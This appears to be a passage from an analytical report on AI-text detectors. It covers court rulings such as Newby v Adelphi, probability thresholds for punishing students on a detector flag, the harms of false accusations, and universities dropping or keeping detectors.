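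Canada has so far relied more on its existing law. Since 1994 its judges have asked whether expert evidence is necessary, whereas Rule 702 requires only that it help. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance applies the ordinary principles of authentication, reliability and weight to suspected AI fabrications, as Lee explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026). The Council also warns about people who dismiss genuine evidence as fake. In one Ontario case it cites, the court accepted that deepfakes exist but rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated police body-camera footage. Ontario is now drafting its own rules for civil cases, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

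### Newby v. Adelphi University

The best-known court defeat for a university that relied on an AI-text detector is *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Supreme Court, Nassau County, 2026). It is a state case, though some reports call it federal, and New York's "Supreme Court" is a trial court.

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, handed in an essay for a course on world civilization that he had written with help from a tutor in a university support programme. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave the essay a zero and reported him after Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%. Newby denied using AI. Oelze wrote in his report that Newby had admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant, but according to Newby's petition, he denied using Grammarly to write the essay. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and Newby reported that both gave it a 0% chance of being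 AI-written.

Adelphi's academic integrity officer, Michael LaCombe, told Newby that he was responsible for a violation and would have to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected LaCombe's team to make its own decision, but that the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they objected again, which he encouraged Newby to do. Newby appealed to LaCombe, who turned him down two days later.

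Judge Randy Sue Marber didn't have to decide whether Newby had used AI. A New York court reviewing a private university's discipline asks whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules. She annulled the finding in January 2026 for these reasons:

- Oelze's email undermined the accusation on which the whole case rested.
- Newby did not get the adviser of his choice that Adelphi's code of conduct promised him.
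- LaCombe had not considered the two favourable detector results.
- LaCombe ruled on the appeal against his own decision.

She ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record and cancelled the penalty, but denied his other requests, which included a refund of tuition.

Nearly all of this concerns procedure. Marber made no finding about Turnitin's accuracy. According to Newsday, Adelphi had called the software "reliable, accurate" in its legal filings and said that Oelze had also used his own judgment. Her point about the email comes closest to a ruling on the evidence, but in the passages she quotes, Oelze objects to how the university handled the case and never says that he now believes Newby. She ruled only that LaCombe should have considered the parents' detectors, not that they were right. If Adelphi had given Newby an adviser, weighed his evidence and sent his appeal to somebody else, the court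 might well have upheld a finding based on the same Turnitin score.

Britain's student-complaints body, the OIA, has reasoned similarly. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* describes a student whose university had flagged an earlier essay, then accepted that the student wrote it. In the later case, the OIA found that the university hadn't properly considered the student's evidence, including essay plans. The university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

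### Cases that institutions won

In 2024 a federal court in Massachusetts refused to order Hingham High School to withdraw a student's punishment while his family's lawsuit continued. Turnitin had flagged his history assignment. The Decoder's *US court ruling backs schools' right to penalize students for AI cheating* reports that the assignment also cited books that don't exist, including one by a "Jane Doe". These citations gave the school a strong case even without the detector, because students who do their own research rarely invent books.

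The University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student, Haishan Yang, over a 2024 exam, and he sued repeatedly. A federal judge dismissed his suit in October 2025, finding that he had received detailed notice of the charge, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal, according to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*. The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026 (Minnesota Lawyer, 2026).

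Accounts differ on how much a detector contributed to Yang's expulsion. Minding the Campus' *UMN Expels Student for AI Use, Yet Faculty Practices Go Unchecked* (2025), an opinion piece, says the hearing "relied heavily on GPTZero". Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* says the accusation rested on a change from his earlier writing style and on ideas the class hadn't covered. The best evidence is in Minnesota Daily's *Ph.D. student sues UMN, files human rights complaint after AI plagiarism expulsion*, which draws on university documents that Yang supplied. Four graders doubted one section of the exam and noticed an acronym that didn't appear in the preparatory reading. They gave the exam questions to ChatGPT and presented its answers alongside Yang's at the hearing. One professor wrote that the similarities seemed "extremely unlikely to be coincidental".

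The graders had in effect made their own comparison samples. But any two competent answers to the same exam question will have a lot in common, so a resemblance to ChatGPT's answers is strong evidence of AI use only if answers by students who didn't use AI resemble them much less.

Other suits are still pending. A student is suing Yale over its alleged use of GPTZero and claims the detector is unreliable and biased, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia*. The *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), published by the commercial site GradPilot, lists a suit filed in May 2026 against the Palo Alto school district over a Turnitin score of 76%. GradPilot reports finding no ruling that a detector was itself unlawful, and says every decision so far has depended on whether the process was fair.

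### Whether a judge would admit a detector score

None of these rulings settles whether a detector score is admissible at trial. The judges were reviewing schools' decisions, and schools don't have to follow the courts' rules of evidence.

A judge applying *Daubert* to a detector would have far better figures than judges had for handwriting in 1960. In tests by Rajendhran and colleagues, Pangram 4's false positive rate was about a tenth of the rate at which examiners in the FBI study wrongly declared a definite match. The tasks are too different to conclude that the software is ten times better, but a judge who admits handwriting opinions could hardly exclude Pangram 4 on its error rate alone.

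The judge would find it harder to decide whether that error rate applies to the essay in the case. Pangram's results don't show how accurate Turnitin is, so a party relying on a score would need tests of the same version of the same detector on similar writing. The party would also have to show that whoever ran the test didn't include material the detector can't handle. The detector's maker might refuse to explain how the software works or what data it was trained on, which would leave the other side little to question.

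A detector result of "human" needs the same scrutiny when the accused offers it, as Newby did. It would do little to clear someone suspected of using a humanizer.

Martone's compromise wouldn't work well for detectors. A handwriting examiner can show jurors how two people form a letter, but a classifier's score gives them nothing comparable to inspect. Courts would do better to let an expert explain how much a flag changes the odds, but not claim that the student cheated. The mathematicians in the Dreyfus case recommended much the same limit.

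### How sure a panel or a jury must be

Adelphi's code requires a finding of misconduct to be based on a "preponderance" of the relevant information, meaning that misconduct is more likely than not. Most American civil cases use the same standard. Some universities, and courts in certain civil cases, require "clear and convincing" evidence, which is a stricter standard. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and this standard applied in the James ossuary trial.

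The table gives the likelihood ratio a flag would need to meet each standard with no other evidence. Courts don't define the two stricter standards in numbers, so their percentages in the table are only illustrations.

| Standard | Probability required | Ratio needed if 10% of essays are AI-written | Ratio needed if 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | More than 50% | More than 9 | More than 99 |
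| Clear and convincing | 75% | 27 | 297 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 95% | 171 | 1,881 |

A flag from OpenAI's withdrawn detector, with a ratio of about 3, would meet none of these standards. Pangram 4's average ratio of about 324 would meet all three at a base rate of 10%, but at 1% it would fall short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The 10% result holds only if the student writes like the people in the tests.

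Even a probability above 50% may not be enough to find someone responsible. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. If the organisers sued one spectator at random, the chance that he hadn't paid would be 50.1%, yet few people think he should lose. By the same reasoning, if 60% of a class used AI on an essay, a panel could find every student responsible without reading any of the essays. Most people would want evidence about the particular student. A detector score is evidence about her essay, but it doesn't show how she wrote it.

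Campus panels sometimes require more evidence than a detector score. Washington State University's *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection Software* (2026) reports that a third of the university's AI cases that went to a hearing between 2023 and 2025 ended with the student found not responsible because the accuser had submitted only a detector result.

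## False accusations and the decision to use a detector

Universities seldom publish how many students they accuse of using AI, and it is even harder to learn how many of those students were innocent. Some of the most detailed figures come from Australian Catholic University (ACU). Its internal documents listed nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to Bergin's *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (2025). Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called these figures "substantially overstated" and said that ACU had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating them.

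If both figures were right, ACU dismissed about 1,500 referrals. Some of the accusations in those referrals may have been correct but lacked enough evidence, and some of the students ACU found guilty may have been innocent. Broadley said that ACU immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's AI detector was the only evidence. But emails and documents obtained by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, indicate that the university regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. ACU dropped the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective.

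Other published figures are weaker evidence of false accusations than they seem. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, estimates that Turnitin wrongly flagged almost 1,485 pieces of work at Washington State University in autumn 2024. Davis, a vice provost, calculated this as 1% of the 148,547 pieces that the university ran through the detector, using the low end of Turnitin's claimed false positive rate. The calculation assumes that humans wrote every piece. If AI had written 10% of them, the same rate would give about 1,337 false flags. The 298 cases in Student Independent News' *298 suspected AI cheating cases at University of Galway* (2026) are suspicions, some of which may have been correct.

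### The harm to students and writers

Curtis and White (2026), in *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, surveyed 771 students at two Australian universities, 22 of whom said they had been investigated for misconduct. For the period of the investigation, more than half of the 22 reported anxiety that would put them in the top 2% of the general population. Only three reported normal levels of depression, anxiety and stress.

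The sample is small, and the students described their feelings from memory. The study also covered every kind of misconduct and included students who had done what the university alleged. It is therefore evidence that an investigation is very stressful, but it doesn't show how much worse a false accusation is than a true one.

Long investigations made the distress worse, according to Curtis and White. ACU took six months to clear a nursing student named Madeleine, and in the meantime her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this is partly why nobody offered her a graduate position, but employers may have had other reasons.

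Many more students fear an accusation than ever face one. Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 2,373 UK students, in which 52% named "being accused of cheating when I did nothing wrong" as a source of stress. The poll was commissioned by Studiosity, which sells support services for students. The fear may be easing. Stephenson and Armstrong's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* reports that accusations of cheating were still among the most common reasons UK undergraduates gave for avoiding AI, but that significantly fewer gave this reason than a year earlier.

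The evidence about professional writers is mostly individual stories. The ghostwriter Sally McGraw told NPR, in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), that a prospective client had rejected her for a book proposal after several detectors flagged her writing sample. McGraw says she wrote the whole sample herself and believes she lost the job because of the flags. The client confirmed running the detectors but said she had chosen another writer for experience and fit.

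McGraw now avoids certain words and sentence constructions, has given up the em dash, and sometimes leaves out commas in the hope that inconsistency will look human. Others add typos on purpose, according to the Reuters Institute. In Maye's *AI Detection Pushed My Students to Use AI* (2026), a student started using AI because she had heard that em dashes could trigger detectors and wanted to protect herself. That could easily backfire, since Pangram 4 flagged about half of one set of human essays after a model had made only minor corrections. These accounts show that a detector can affect writers it never flags, though not how many people change their style.

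### What missed cases cost

In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey of 1,054 UK undergraduates, 12% said they had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 8% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. Some of them may have had permission. In a different survey, 5.2% of students who habitually used AI admitted using it always or most of the time even when they knew it was forbidden (Times Higher Education, *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds*, 2026). People tend to under-report cheating, so the true share is probably higher.

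Cheating of this kind takes little effort. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) quotes research published in November by England's higher education regulator and Advance HE, which found that students could use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with "limited engagement". The research collected the informed opinions of 244 staff and 91 students but did not test how well AI essays score.

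If enough students cheat, a degree becomes weaker evidence that its holder learned anything. Honest graduates' degrees then lose some of their value, and a nurse who never learned to calculate a dose could harm a patient. These harms are easy to overlook because they fall on many people who will never know about the undetected cheating, whereas a falsely accused student can describe exactly what happened to her.

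AI-written submissions also make more work for editors. *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine, received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021. By February 2023 the number had doubled, largely because of AI, and its editor, Neil Clarke, temporarily closed submissions. He told NPR that his workload has risen by about 30%. The Authors Guild says that AI-written work from a reputable publisher can make readers distrust the whole industry. Requarth notes in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* that Pangram flagged *Shy Girl*, a novel that the publisher Hachette cancelled. Cancelling a book because of such a flag avoids deceiving readers if the flag is right, but unfairly deprives an author of publication if it is wrong.

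### When a flag justifies punishment

Suppose a university panel thinks the probability that a student broke the rules is *p*. Let C1 be the cost of punishing an innocent student and C2 the cost of letting a guilty one go. Punishing her has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and letting her go has an expected cost of p × C2. Punishment is the less costly choice if

p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

which rearranges to

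p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means C1 is ten times C2, the panel should punish only if *p* is above 10/11 (about 91%), or odds of guilt better than 10 to 1. With no other evidence, a flag would justify punishment only if its likelihood ratio were above 90 when 10% of the essays are AI-written, or above 990 when 1% are.

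| Likelihood ratio of a flag | Probability of AI writing at a 10% base rate | Probability at a 1% base rate | Lowest base rate that gives 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 324 (Pangram 4's average: 97.3% against 0.3%) | 97% | 77% | 3% |
| 90 (90% against 1%) | 91% | 48% | 10% |
| 4 (4% against 1%, when AI users disguise their text) | 31% | 4% | 71% |

The detector with a ratio of 90 barely reaches the required probability at a 10% base rate and would fall short of it at a slightly lower one. A panel doesn't usually know the base rate that precisely.

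The table also counts everyone who submitted AI-written text as guilty. Palmer (2026), in *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?*, reports that universities don't agree on where acceptable AI help ends and dishonesty begins. Suppose a Pangram flag makes it 97% likely that AI wrote an essay, but one in ten AI-written essays came from a student who followed the rules. The probability of guilt is then about 87%, too low to meet Blackstone's ratio.

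Some teachers accuse students on far weaker evidence. One message to Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland, included a screenshot showing a 30.76% probability that she had used AI, according to NPR (2025). Even if that number were a true probability, she would have been more than twice as likely to be innocent as guilty.

### Who should set the costs

The ten-to-one ratio is a moral judgment, and people disagree about it. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (Thompson, 2023) cites evidence that the public thinks the ratio is too high, and that many people consider a false acquittal almost as bad as a false conviction. At two to one, the required probability falls to 67%. With a 1% base rate, a Pangram flag would then be enough to punish a student, which it isn't at ten to one.

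Thompson's model of a simple legal system also gives credit for correct verdicts. Convicting a guilty person or acquitting an innocent one scores +1, a false acquittal −1, and a false conviction −10. Convicting an innocent person instead of acquitting him therefore loses 11 points, and acquitting a guilty person instead of convicting him loses 2. The probability of guilt required to convict is 11/13, or about 85%. Two panels could therefore both say they follow Blackstone but use different thresholds, depending on whether they give credit for correct verdicts.

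Forensic examiners make this kind of choice when they decide how similar two fingerprints must be to declare a match. In Thompson's model, which he fitted to a study of real examiners, lowering the threshold by about a quarter of a standard deviation cuts the likelihood ratio of a match from about 500 to about 250.

He then asked which threshold gives the best total score. If 10% of suspects are guilty, the strictest one he tried does best, and if 90% are guilty, the loosest does. But 8.1% of innocent suspects are convicted under the loosest threshold, compared with 0.6% under the strictest. An innocent person would face about 13 times the risk just because most of the other suspects were guilty. The legal scholar E. K. Cheng objects to this kind of trade-off and argues that courts should first keep the risk to any innocent person acceptably low. The same objection applies to a university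 that lowers its threshold for a course with a lot of cheating, because honest students on that course would face a higher risk of false accusation.

Thompson thinks examiners shouldn't set the threshold alone. Weighing a false conviction against a false acquittal takes legal and social judgment, and examiners have no special training in this. They also learn about the rest of the case mostly from police and prosecutors, whose account may be slanted. If an examiner lowers the threshold because she has heard that the suspect confessed, jurors may count the confession twice, once directly and once through her result. But examiners can't be neutral either, because any threshold favours one kind of error over the other. Thompson suggests that they set thresholds with legal professionals, or report a likelihood ratio and leave the decision to others.

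Like the examiner, a detector company can measure error rates but has no special knowledge of how a university should weigh an innocent student's degree against an undetected cheat. Yet the company makes that choice for customers who keep its default threshold. Moorhouse and Jia report in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* (2026) that some universities now set their own score above which they may take disciplinary action. Staff and students could agree in advance on how bad a false accusation is relative to a missed cheat, and publish the ratio. The panel could then ask the company only for error rates on similar essays.

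### Who pays for errors

People who reject an artwork as inauthentic can face large legal costs. In 2007 the collector Joe Simon-Whelan sued the Andy Warhol Foundation and its authentication board, which had twice refused to accept a self-portrait he owned as a Warhol. By the time he dropped the suit in 2010, the foundation had spent about $7 million on its defence. In 2011 it announced that it would close the board. The committees that authenticated works by Jean-Michel Basquiat and Keith Haring closed in 2012, amid similar worries about legal costs.

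The Warhol foundation stopped giving opinions because of the cost of defending them, even though it hadn't lost in court. Owners of genuine works therefore lost a way to have them confirmed. Making examiners liable for every disputed verdict can drive out careful examiners as well as careless ones.

Companies that make AI detectors face much less of this pressure. The owner of a rejected Warhol may have millions of dollars at stake, but an accused student usually has little money and no contract with the company. Turnitin warns on its website that its AI reports "may not always be accurate" and that nobody should use them as "the sole basis for adverse actions against a student". This is good advice, but it leaves the university responsible for the consequences. Alexios Mantzarlis, who tested Pangram and found weaknesses, told the Reuters Institute that detector companies depend on large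 institutions that pay to use the tools for important decisions, which he considers the worst way to use them.

California State University's campuses together paid an extra $163,000 for Turnitin's AI detection in 2025, according to Local News Matters. The risk of losing customers like this gives Turnitin some reason to keep false positives low, but only if the university finds out about them.

Sellers of fake detectors have the opposite incentive, because they profit from false positives. AFP's *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* (2026) describes tools that flag people's writing as AI-generated and then offer to rewrite it for a fee. Pro-government influencers in Hungary used results from one such tool, JustDone, to support an unfounded claim that AI had written an opposition campaign document.

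The accusations at ACU took up students' time and caused them worry. Integrity officers asked some students for handwritten notes and internet search histories to rule out AI use, a practice the university says it has ended. A university could take more of this burden off students by setting a deadline for each case and leaving the transcript unmarked until it reaches a finding. Courts may not fully compensate students, since the judge in Newby's case cleared his record but refused to order a tuition refund.

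### Uses with cheaper errors

The cost rule also covers decisions less serious than punishment. The cost ratios below are invented, and other people might reasonably choose different ones.

| What someone does after a flag | Cost of a false flag compared with a miss | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves a submission to the back of the queue | 1 to 4 | 20% | 2.25 |
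| Asks the writer about the text | 1 to 1 | 50% | 9 |
| Rejects the submission | 3 to 1 | 75% | 27 |
| Punishes the writer | 10 to 1 | 91% | 90 |

Estimating the share of AI text in a large collection does even less harm to individuals, because nobody acts on any single flag. Mantzarlis thinks Pangram is probably solid for this, though he is "extremely worried" about its use in individual cases. A newsroom could use such an estimate to decide whether it needs a policy on AI, but the estimate wouldn't show how many people had broken a rule. CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* makes this point about its own headline figure, which includes AI use that students disclosed.

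Sorting submissions is also fairly safe if a person eventually reads the ones at the back of the queue. Clarke doesn't run manuscripts through detectors himself, but he thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. If the editor never reads the flagged submissions, though, the detector is in effect rejecting them, and it needs to meet the higher standard.

A flag can also prompt a teacher to look more closely at an essay. In the Washington State University Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, teachers say they used flags to decide when to compare an essay with the student's earlier writing. Before talking to the student, the teacher should read the essay and prepare questions about its argument and sources. The talk does little harm only if the teacher is really trying to find out how the essay was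 written. A message that opens with a screenshot of a score, like the one Ostovitz received, is already an accusation.

An editor can turn down a story without proving anything, so one rejection may do little damage. But if many editors use the same detector, a writer whose natural style triggers it could lose job after job. A cautious editor would read a flagged story and, if she liked it, ask for drafts or a second sample. If she still has doubts, she can follow Clarke's advice that submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation."

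Punishment needs evidence that doesn't depend on the style of the text. Suppose 1% of essays are AI-written, and a detector is 90 times as likely to flag an AI essay as a human one. The probability that a flagged essay is AI-written is then 48%. Suppose the teacher also finds that the essay cites a book that doesn't exist. If that is 20 times as likely in an AI essay as in a human one, and independent of the flag, the probability rises to about 95%. A second detector would rarely add as much.

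Publishing someone's score can also be a punishment, even when the detector is right. *No One Has Run the AI Studies* (Saunders, 2026) describes two professors whose opinion pieces drew public criticism in August 2026 after people posted or printed their Pangram scores, which correctly indicated some use of AI. The economist Ricardo Hausmann had used AI to shorten his essay, which broke a *Financial Times* rule that he said he hadn't known about. The mathematician Zvezdelina Stankova had used AI to edit hers, which her publisher allowed, but a student newspaper still printed her score of 33%.

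### Universities that dropped detectors and those that kept them

Vanderbilt University turned off Turnitin's AI detection in August 2023. It had calculated that a 1% false positive rate would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers submitted in 2022, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). *Catching the wrong students* (2026), by the British policy institute HEPI, recounts that UCLA and UC San Diego followed in 2024, the University of Waterloo in Canada in September 2025, and Curtin University in Australia in January 2026. HEPI complains that UK universities have not done the same. Washington State cancelled its detector in February 2026, and Davis lists six other large American universities that don't allow detectors in misconduct cases, including Berkeley and Michigan State.

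Most of these universities give the same reasons. University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites research that found detectors unreliable and biased against students whose first language isn't English. The three reliability studies it names are from 2023 and 2024, so they can't show how good the newest detectors are. But these universities were paying for Turnitin, not Pangram 4. Davis adds that only instructors at Washington State could see Turnitin's result, so students had no chance to notice and explain a problem first. That objection would also apply to a more accurate detector.

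Even with Pangram 4's average false positive rate of 0.3%, a term's work at Washington State could produce about 445 false flags. Whether that is too many depends on what the university does with a flag. It already barred cases that rested on a detector alone. When it cancelled its detector, teachers objected that it had done so largely because of uses it already prohibited. They also asked what would replace the tool, especially for online and writing-heavy courses.

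Dropping AI detectors doesn't end false accusations, because teachers can still accuse students on a hunch. Students at ACU kept complaining about accusations after the university gave up Turnitin's detector. In Russell and colleagues' test, people who didn't use chatbots for writing flagged about half of the human-written articles as AI-written, far more than any good detector does. A ban on detectors therefore protects students only if the university also stops teachers from treating their own suspicions as proof. Washington State tells instructors that suspicion alone can't support a finding, though instructors may not always follow that rule.

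Other institutions are adding detectors. In *AI Detectors in College Classrooms*, Sharkey (2026) described colleges increasingly connecting Turnitin and Pangram to Canvas, the software students use to submit their work, to scan every assignment automatically. Earlier the same month, AFP reported in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) that American universities were turning away from detectors. Sharkey was writing from experience, not a survey, and both trends could be real.

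Some teachers use detection as one check among several. In *A brief update*, Mills says she also looks at what students share about their writing process and may ask to meet them before assigning a grade. She tells students she won't assume they are dishonest if they object to any of this. In autumn 2025 she saw significantly more essays flagged than before, and wondered whether Turnitin had changed its software. Teachers can't easily tell a software change from a rise in cheating, so they have good reason to rely on other evidence too.

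### Changing the task

Many universities are trying to make it matter less who wrote an essay. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 65% of students said assessment had changed significantly in response to AI. The University of Sydney has a "two-lane" system, in which some assessments are secure and others allow AI. Danny Liu, who helped develop it, told the ABC, "We want to verify whether a student is learning, not whether they're cheating." Indiana University's Kelley School of Business approves no detectors and encourages professors to redesign their assignments, according to *A major university just banned AI detectors* in Tom's Guide.

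HEPI recommends staged submissions and oral defences. An oral defence can reveal whether a student understands her essay, but examining 200 students for fifteen minutes each takes 50 hours of staff time, before any marking. It can also give the wrong result, since a student who wrote a good essay may explain it badly because she is nervous or speaking a second language. Supervised exams take less staff time per student, though they don't suit online courses.

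Publishers can also set rules that don't require anyone to decide whether AI wrote a paper. In October 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap response to AI. Honest authors with three papers ready have to wait a few weeks to submit the third, but nobody accuses them of anything. The limit didn't immediately reduce the load on moderators, because submissions rose to a then-record 42,152 that month, as Times Higher Education reported.
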